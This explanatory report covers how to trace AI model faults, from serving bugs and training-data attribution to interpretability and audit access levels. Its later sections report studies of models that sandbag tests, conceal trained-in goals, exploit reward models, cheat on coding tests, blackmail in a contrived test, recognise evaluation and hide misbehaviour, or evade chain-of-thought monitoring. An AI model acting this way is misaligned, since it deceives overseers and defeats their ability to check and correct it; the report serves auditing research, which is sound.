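| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Some requests went to servers meant for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious syntax errors in code | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 |
| Faulty choice of tokens | 25–26 August | The most probable next token sometimes dropped out of consideration | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

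Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. The first bug initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If each task in a 500-task benchmark took one request, the bug would have affected only about four tasks, too few to change the score noticeably. Anthropic says it missed the problem in testing partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

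On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the first bug much worse. In the worst hour, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A user whose request had reached the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had repeated trouble while others saw none. For the same reason, 300 test requests from one account are not independent of each other.

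Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further, though Anthropic doesn't estimate by how much. The company limits when its engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the failures they needed to reproduce. Loosening the rules would have exposed many private conversations to find a fault in a few of them, so it makes sense to ask affected users to send examples instead. Anthropic encourages this and says it will build better tools for investigating such reports.

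The third bug shows why changing one part at a time can fail to reveal the cause of a fault. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem that also hid this deeper bug. They removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the cause. Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working from broken versions, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

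A second series of faults, in spring 2026, came from the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding tool to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to make the tool faster. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more.

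The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. The instruction about length had also passed weeks of testing. Engineers identified it by removing lines from the prompt and running a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

None of the three changes affected Anthropic's API, so two customers using a model with the same name could see different behaviour. For a fault like this, a trace needs to record the product version and reasoning effort as well as the model name.

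### Checking which model a host is running

A company that hosts an open-weight model may run a compressed copy to save money or add its own instructions. Comparing the hosted model's outputs with those of a trusted copy is a much better way to detect such changes than asking the model what it is, because its answer may come from the added instructions or from its training data.

If the host returns log-probabilities, the company can run a few dozen fixed passages through the host's model and through its own copy of the weights. If the two models are the same, the log-probabilities should be nearly the same. Different types of hardware produce small differences, so the company should first compare two copies it trusts to see how large those differences normally are.

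Without log-probabilities, the company can compare how often each answer appears on the host and on the trusted copy. Suppose a vague message goes to Billing in 120 of 200 runs on the trusted copy and in 90 of 200 on the host, with the same settings. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 25, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Vague messages make better tests than clear ones, which almost any model would route correctly. The company should use several vague messages, repeat any suspicious result with new runs, and mix the test messages with ordinary traffic so the host can't easily treat them differently.

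If a host's output differs from that of a trusted copy of the model, the difference doesn't identify the cause. The host may be using another model, a compressed copy, different default settings or a hidden prompt, or it may have a bug. If the outputs match, that is evidence only about the kinds of messages tested. With a closed model, the only trusted copy is usually the developer's own API, which can also have faults. In August 2025, a fault corrupted Claude's output on Anthropic's API but not on other companies' platforms.

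The company needs a similar check over time to detect silent updates. Where the API allows it, the company should request a dated version of the model instead of a general name that may later point to a new one. It should also log the version the API reports with each answer. Because behaviour can change while the name stays the same, the company should send the model the same set of messages every day and compare the answers.

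Suppose the service desk uses 200 messages in its daily check, and about 6 of the answers differ from the original ones on a normal day. If it raises an alarm at 13 or more changed answers, chance alone will set it off on fewer than 1% of days. A fault that spoils 1% of answers would add about two changes a day and would probably go unnoticed, so the company should also track how often staff move messages to a different team. When the alarm goes off, the company can check the stored traces to see whether its own prompt, documents or code changed that day. It should rule out those changes before blaming the host.

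## Tracing a model's behaviour to its training data and internal workings

If model A still sends refund requests to Sales after the service desk has corrected its handbook, prompt and code and tried another host, the fault probably comes from the model's training. Three kinds of evidence can help find the fault's source, and all need more access than an ordinary API gives.

| Evidence | Access needed | What it can show | Test that could prove it wrong |
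|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | The full training data and an index of it | Where the model could have met a phrase | Remove the matching passages, retrain, and see whether the output changes |
| Influence estimates | Training data and weights | Which examples probably made an output more likely | Retrain without the top-ranked examples, and again without the same number of random ones |
| Activations | Weights, and for some methods labelled examples or an earlier copy of the model | Which concepts the model computed, and what training changed | Strengthen or suppress the pattern and see whether the behaviour changes |

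Until someone runs the test in the last column, the evidence only identifies a suspect.

### Searching the training data for matching text

OLMoTrace is a public tool that finds passages in a model's training data that match its answer word for word. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears verbatim in the training data and isn't part of a longer match.
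2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, which tend to be long or contain unusual words. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and the answer.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the index lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so the program can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

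In one example, an OLMo model solved a competition mathematics problem, and the tool found a line of the model's calculation verbatim in the post-training data. This is a good reason to suspect that the model learned the step there. But the same line may appear in other forms elsewhere, and the model might have produced it without that document. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the output or as evidence that the output is true.

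Text search can also miss the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Every new name breaks the match, so the tool ranked the true source much lower than another method did on passages longer than 15 tokens.

Sometimes the training data contains hardly any text that matches the behaviour. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) studied models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer in each pair of answers. DPO moved the Tulu 3 model's choice of brand 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o recommends (90% interval 2 to 14), though the training pairs hardly ever named a brand. In similar data for OLMo 3, the preferred answers in 260,000 pairs named the relevant brands three times. A single model had judged Tulu's pairs, so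 Tulu may have picked up that model's taste from answers about other subjects.

### Estimating which examples caused an output

The direct way to test a training example's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and compare. Nobody can do that for each of billions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training example z and an output q, the score is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

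L is the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. For text, it is the negative log-probability. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how much the loss on z would change if each weight increased slightly. The Hessian, H, describes how those gradients change as the weights change. Its inverse converts the gradient into an estimated shift in the weights. A positive score means that removing z would make q less likely.

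For a model with one weight, 1,000 training examples, ∇L(q) = 0.6, ∇L(z) = 0.5 and H = 2, the score is 0.6 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.15. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00015, the estimated fall in q's log-probability if z were absent from the training data.

For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it. The simplest method leaves H out and compares the two gradients directly. Two others, TrackStar and K-FAC, estimate a simplified H from an extra pass through the training data. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point of lowest error, which rarely happens with language models.

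Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether these methods find the right data. They trained one small model on a full training set and another on the same set after removing every sentence they could find with a certain property. They then took outputs that only the first model got right and looked for the removed sentences among the ten examples with the highest influence.

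The share of the top ten examples that had the property varied widely. It reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars". For choosing between "himself" and "herself", the best figure was 30%, while an ordinary word search scored 100%. For facts, the best figure was 35% in one training set and 26% in another. On Wikipedia, 66% of the top examples named only one of the two things a fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% named both.

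A low share doesn't necessarily mean the method failed, because a model may learn "the boy hurt himself" partly from "the boy hurt his knee". Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the unexpected examples were indirectly relevant, though their models were tiny and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. They also ranked examples by how much more each one supported a correct sentence than an incorrect one, and the method needed that contrast for two of the four grammatical patterns. A company investigating a fault should therefore supply both versions, such as the same message labelled Billing and labelled Sales.

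*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports a claim about the data. An evaluator should therefore ask which methods the developer tried, as well as which one it reported.

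Checking by retraining is expensive for developers of base models. The retraining for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar in small models, took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or €17,000 at €3 an hour. Retraining costs much less for a company that fine-tunes its own model. If a run takes three GPU-hours and the training messages come from ten sources, leaving out each source in turn costs €90. Running each version three times, to account for randomness in training, costs €270. At that price, the service desk can measure each source's effect directly instead of estimating it.

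### Reading the activations

A probe is a simple classifier that looks for one concept in a model's activations. Researchers run the model on texts that show the concept and texts that don't, and find the direction w that best separates the two sets of activations. The score of a new text is

s = w · (h − μ)

where h is the text's average activation and μ is the average over all texts. A high score shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but the model may not use it. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding w to the activations while the model runs, or subtracting it, and watching whether the behaviour changes.

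Someone has to choose a probe's concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody listed. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations as a sum of a few patterns from a list of thousands:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a pattern and each f is its strength. For any given text, nearly all the strengths are zero. A person or a language model then reads the texts in which a pattern is strongest and labels the pattern. The label can be wrong in the same way as a description of a weak slice, so it needs testing on new texts and by steering.

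Both methods need extra training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead uses a model's individual neurons, which need none. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model also helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had deliberately hidden in the fine-tuned model. This comparison requires a copy of the model from before fine-tuning.

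Anthropic researchers have also built the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report a version that more reliably finds the intermediate results of the model's reasoning, though they present it as early work.

### Whether the evidence leads to a repair

Early tests of explanations were discouraging. In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues gave people image classifiers, some with deliberate defects, and highlighted the parts of each picture that supposedly mattered to the model. People mostly judged the models by their predictions and made little use of the highlighting. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues trained models to rely on hidden cues, such as a tag on an X-ray or a blurred background. Three kinds of explanation, including rankings of training examples, were ineffective when users didn't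 already know which cue to look for. Highlighting also sometimes pointed to a cue the model did not use.

Recent investigations have had more success, often with simpler evidence. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

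OpenAI then compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same training tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets. As training went on, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. This probably explains why the habit spread to ordinary conversations.

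OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. But GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause, used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress them. The evidence for the cause is strong, but the account includes no figures for a model retrained without the reward. The investigation mostly required counting words. An outsider could have done some of the counting, but couldn't have seen the reward scores.

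In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, investigated OLMo 2 7B and also retrained it. The model refused certain harmful requests before DPO but often complied afterwards if the request also included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

The researchers collected 150 prompts on which the two versions differed. For each prompt, they subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, then averaged the results. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the average. In the top pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The researchers then changed the data and repeated the training.

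| Change to the training pairs | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in the top-ranked pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

Swapping lowered the model's mathematics score slightly, while the other two changes did not. Once the probe existed, using it to rank all the pairs cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model that read every pair. Both alternatives did better than the probe when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs.

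In later work, Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* used activations to predict, before training, what a model would learn from a set of preference data. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the model learned. They also revealed changes that nobody would have thought to test for, including a new tendency to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. To test the method, the researchers added references to goblins to the data, which made the model mention goblins in about half its responses. The method found the planted data and removed the effect.

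After training, the model gave many more web links, almost all of them invented, and flattered users who asked nonsensical physics questions. Goodfire found what caused both problems but could not fully fix either one.

All of this required more than the finished model. Ai2, the institute behind Olmo, says its releases supplied the individual preferred and rejected answers, copies of the model from different stages of training, the training recipes and a standard set of tests.

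### When removing the suspect data changes nothing

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried similar methods on a wider range of behaviours. They first introduced a fault by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| How the examples were chosen | Badly misaligned answers after retraining |
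|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 18.7% |
| At random | 13.9% |
| A close relative of K-FAC | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations before and after training | 6.1% |
| Probe | 2.7% |
| A language model reading each example | 0.0% |

The methods did much worse on habits that OLMo 3 had picked up from its normal training data, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible for a habit usually reduced it no more than removing a random 10%, with the clear exception of refusing harmful requests. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", but the model used the phrase as often after the removal as before. Deleting every bold marker from the data didn't reduce bold type either.

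Rosser and Lee suspect that most of these habits already existed in the model, and that training it on almost any assistant-style answers brings them out together. When they trained it only on coding problems, the habits still appeared, though some were weaker, and refusal did not increase. The experiment used LoRA and about 25,000 examples, so full training might give different results.

This result is compatible with Goodfire's, because Goodfire's clearest success also concerned refusals. So there is good evidence that removing training data can fix refusals and planted faults, but weak evidence that it can fix general style.

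A model's behaviour may depend more on which model wrote its training answers than on the individual examples. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had only had supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on example answers. This version was often confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Both traits disappeared when a different model wrote the answers to a small set of prompts, but both remained when those prompts were simply dropped. Recording which models wrote or judged the training data takes little work and could save developers a long search for the cause of a behaviour.

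Knowing which training stage produced a behaviour also narrows the search. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* attributes most of Gemini's safety-related traits to the first large training run combined with SFT, rather than to reinforcement learning. The researchers don't claim this holds for other developers' models, and OpenAI's goblins, for example, came from a reinforcement learning reward.

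Causes that are subtle and spread across the training data remain hard to find. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) reports that language models are good at finding the documents responsible for a behaviour when the behaviour is obvious in the text. But a model trained on another model's answers can pick up its unwanted traits even after researchers remove every document that clearly shows them.

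### Chain of thought as evidence

A chain of thought can reveal a misread instruction or a false assumption in seconds, but it is less reliable as a record of everything that influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested this on 12 open-weight reasoning models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's suggestion that a certain option was correct. It then checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint in the 10,276 cases where the hint changed the answer.

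The share of hints that models acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied with the kind of hint, and was 53.9% for hints that appealed to a user's opinion. In earlier tests by Anthropic researchers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Small differences between such figures mean little, because three ways of grading the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

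Young also searched for keywords and found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, although a short answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, someone who reads only the answer misses much of the evidence.

Customers of closed models often can't see a model's full reasoning. By 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were giving API users summaries of their newest models' reasoning instead of the full text. Releasing the full text would help competitors train their own models, and could reveal material that the developer would filter from an answer. But a summary may omit the sentence that explains a fault, and the customer can't check whether it has.

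Even developers are learning less from the full text of a model's reasoning. The model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well OpenAI can monitor the model's chain of thought, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the evidence that the model can evade monitoring comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so, and that the company has seen no sign of reasoning hidden in unrelated text. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

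If a chain of thought doesn't mention a factor, that is only weak evidence that the factor didn't affect the model's output. For example, a model may have routed a refund request to Sales because the request contained the word "order", even if its chain of thought never mentions that word.

### Interpretability as a debugging tool

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to understand models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team turned during 2025 from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring the results. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now concentrates on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words.

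The case against using interpretability for everyday debugging is that simpler methods often work as well or better. OpenAI found the source of its goblin problem by comparing words and rewards. On Rosser and Lee's planted fault, a language model that only read the examples beat every other method. Probes and sparse autoencoders also take expertise to build, and a plausible label can mislead people who rely on it.

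The case for examining a model's internal workings is strongest when its outputs are misleading. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda, gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in some of Anthropic's tests. The model had recognised that it was being tested, and when Anthropic suppressed the activation patterns linked to that recognition, some misbehaviour returned. Reading more of the model's answers would not have revealed this. Lindsey argues that such methods are becoming more urgent as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

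Interpretability is also useful when nobody knows what to look for, as with the fish stories, or when there is too much data for a language model to read cheaply. For a known fault in a small dataset, it makes more sense to start by counting words, reading examples and retraining without the suspect examples. The service desk can do all of this with its own fine-tuning data. If the fault comes from a closed base model, the desk can only send the developer messages that reliably reproduce the fault, along with the model version and settings, and ask for an investigation.

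## What an audit finds at each level of access

The service desk can only send messages to model A and read its answers. An external evaluator may have the same access, or may also get the model's weights, its training data and the developer's internal reports. An audit that finds no fault is much stronger evidence with this additional access, so readers need to know what access the auditors had.

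### Four kinds of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access by what it lets an auditor do.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to any input | Test sets, and attempts to provoke bad answers |
| Grey-box | Also some internal information, such as log-probabilities or some activations | Attempts guided by how probable the model finds each answer |
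| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune | Attacks calculated from gradients, probes, steering, training that brings out hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results, help from staff | Tracing a problem to its source, checking the developer's claims |

Even limited grey-box access can save an auditor a lot of work. If a model without a chain of thought chooses a harmful option 1% of the time, an auditor may need hundreds of samples to see that choice once, but can read the 1% from the log-probabilities of a single run.

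Outside-the-box access is independent of the other three, since an auditor can study the training data without having the weights. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's servers but can't copy the weights.

Researchers disagree about which level of access some techniques belong to. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box, while a newer scheme counts fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box. An audit report is therefore clearer if it lists what the auditors could do.

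### Levels of access and the EU Code

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. It combines the three into access levels AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the level below.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access before release, including versions without safety training, the full chain of thought and the option to switch filters off | Log-probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning on the auditor's data | Activations, gradients, any kind of fine-tuning, direct access to the filters |
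| Information | System prompt, outline of the training data, list of safeguards, statements about internal tests | Detailed test methods, settings used in the product | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | A minor update or low-risk model | A large gain in capability | A model whose release depends on the results |

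The scheme is meant to clarify what counts as the "appropriate" access that model developers should give external evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice. According to Charnock and colleagues, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the Code doesn't specify what any of these involves. They match the three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, though this is their own interpretation, and they warn that meeting one of the standards doesn't guarantee compliance with the Code.

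The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025, too little even for AL1. A week is enough to run existing tests but rarely enough to build new ones or repeat those that failed. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes another four-level scale, which rates how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, so no current audit can rule this out, whatever access the auditors have.

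### The case against relying on outputs alone

Auditors who try 1,000 random inputs of one kind and see no failures can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of inputs of that kind cause one. They learn nothing about other kinds of input, such as messages containing a secret trigger phrase. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can test more than a tiny share of possible inputs, so the result depends on what the auditors thought to try. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers on those tests without fixing the underlying fault.

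With white-box access, auditors rely less on guesswork because they can use gradients to calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by calculating them on an open-weight model and then trying them on the closed ones. Auditors can also use fine-tuning, sometimes with only a few examples, to bring back harmful abilities that a developer has trained a model not to show.

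Casper and colleagues argue that activations can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With black-box tests, the auditor can only find examples of this or fail to find them. If a classifier can't predict the user's politics from the model's activations, the model is less likely to be using that information. This isn't proof, because the classifier may be too weak to detect the information.

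*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access. Auditors can use the same black-box tests on any model, and outputs are direct evidence of how the system behaves. A harmful answer also needs less interpretation than a pattern of activations. Casper and colleagues agree that querying a model is useful but object to audits that stop there. It is harder to determine how much each further kind of access adds.

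### Human teams searching for a hidden goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They also trained it to conceal this goal. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal.

| Teams | Access | Found the goal |
|---|---|---|
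| Three | Weights and training data | All three |
| One | API only | No |

This suggests that deeper access helped, but only four teams took part. Even if access made no difference, there was a one in four chance that the one team to fail would be the team with only an API. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result also doesn't show how much each helped. Anthropic reports that black-box attempts to expose a replica of the model failed, which makes it more plausible that the fourth team failed because of its limited access.

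Access to a model's internal workings helped much less in a contest at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team built five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning that they hid their true abilities in tests, and the other three were normal apart from distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

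The auditors spent 160 person-hours on prompts, transcripts and probes, and classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and labelled all three normal models as sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models, they classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

But fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the normal models too, so a higher score after training didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning models this way before measuring their abilities, to remove any sandbagging. Auditors can then get a better estimate of what a model can do, even if they never learn whether it was sandbagging.

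In the contest, one team of auditors examined models built to fool them. Audits do better when a model does not try to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit methods on five models. A person working with an automated agent caught all three models trained to sabotage the company openly and did not flag the two harmless ones.

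### An AI agent auditing 56 models

Auditing contests between human teams are slow, and a team can't repeat one after learning the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent instead, which let them run more than 11,000 audits. In copies of Llama 3.3 70B, they planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests.

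There are 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using a weaker method on one model in each pair and a stronger method on the other.

The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was auditing. It had at most one other tool in each experiment. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if at least one was right.

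| Extra tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues plain text, with no chat format | 34.5–35.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling: the auditor chooses the first words of the model's answer | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, with prompts written by another model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with prompts written by another model | 53.2% |
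| Prefilling, with prompts written by another model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

All of these tools except steering count as black-box, but the three best don't work through an ordinary chat window. The auditor has to control the raw text the model receives, including the markers that separate the user's words from the model's.

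The five white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in words. The tools helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had the same weaker training but had learned from conversations, and they reduced success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training. Across all four kinds of model, the average gain was about zero.

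There are some useful exceptions to the average. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when users discussed specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed patterns related to regulation. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits using text completion with generated prompts.

### Why good evidence didn't always help the agent

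Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent then failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest three explanations for this "tool-to-agent gap".

The agent often hardly used the tool. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the audits where it was available. When it could prefill the model's answers, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. This explains why the same three techniques worked much better when another model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

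Misleading results also distracted the agent from better lines of inquiry. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent time investigating those faults. When the agent had read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model roughly one-third as often as it did without them.

The agent didn't always guess right, even when it had relevant evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the visible tests. The sparse autoencoder revealed patterns about competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. To check for that kind of cheating, the agent would first have had to think of it.

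A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, might close much of this gap. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may depend less on how a tool presents its results. AuditBench is therefore better evidence of what a weak agent could do with these tools than of how much activations can reveal. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also reports that activation oracles gave agents no clear gains.

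### What planted behaviours can't tell us

Researchers plant behaviours in models so that they know what an audit should find. But training a model narrowly on one behaviour can leave unusual traces in its activations, which might make the behaviour easier to find than one that developed naturally.

The training can also damage the model in ways that make a tool look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 small models with planted habits. They used the logit lens, one of AuditBench's five white-box tools, which reads a model's unfinished predictions from its middle layers. The logit lens revealed the habit better in models whose general knowledge had stayed closer to the original's (a correlation of 0.76). It is therefore hard to say whether planted behaviours make white-box tools look better or worse overall. *Would this change your answer?*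 (2026) also says it is unclear whether the gains measured this way carry over to natural behaviours.

Attempts to plant a behaviour in a model may sometimes fail. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them in an experiment, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it. It also had to do so more often than the original model, with the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

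The screening doesn't invalidate the main results. The 13 were smaller models based on Qwen3-14B, while the success rates above come from the Llama versions. Sheshadri and colleagues found that every Llama version showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama did. Flattery is one example of the difference, since the flattering Qwen model failed the screening but the agent reliably identified flattery in the Llama versions just by chatting with them. The screening is still a good reason to check each planted behaviour before using a model to compare tools, because an auditor can hardly be blamed for missing a behaviour that the model rarely shows.

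### Whether the two experiments conflict

Every team with deep access succeeded in the human contest, but the white-box tools in AuditBench added almost nothing on average. Both results can be right because the experiments tested different kinds of access. The human teams could search the training data as well as the weights, while AuditBench's agent got activations but no training data. The investigator in AuditBench was also a small AI model instead of a team of people.

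AuditBench's best tools may have worked because they recovered some of the training data. Text completion has a model continue plain text, and some of the models had learned their behaviour from plain documents. With generated prompts, this tool succeeded in 83% to 87% of audits of those models. User sampling, which has the model write a user's message, gave a similar glimpse of the training conversations. When the agent used it on a model that only ever praised Anthropic researchers, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

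On this reading, both experiments suggest that training data is particularly valuable to an auditor, and that reading activations is a weaker substitute. Neither tested this directly, which would require giving some teams only the weights and others only the data. The data may also help less with real models, because a planted behaviour comes from a small, concentrated set of examples, and Rosser and Lee's results suggest that many ordinary habits don't.

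Charnock and colleagues add that data can't fully replace access to the model's internals. They think a behaviour that depends on a secret trigger may be very hard to find from outputs, even for an auditor who has the whole dataset.

### Audits that train the model

AuditBench's white-box tools read or adjusted activations, but access to the weights also lets auditors train the model. Kane and colleagues' method tests for a suspected behaviour by fine-tuning the model on blatant examples of it, while updating only a small, random part of the numbers that fine-tuning would normally change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily than one that doesn't. Their measure is

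R = (score after training the small part) / (score after training everything)

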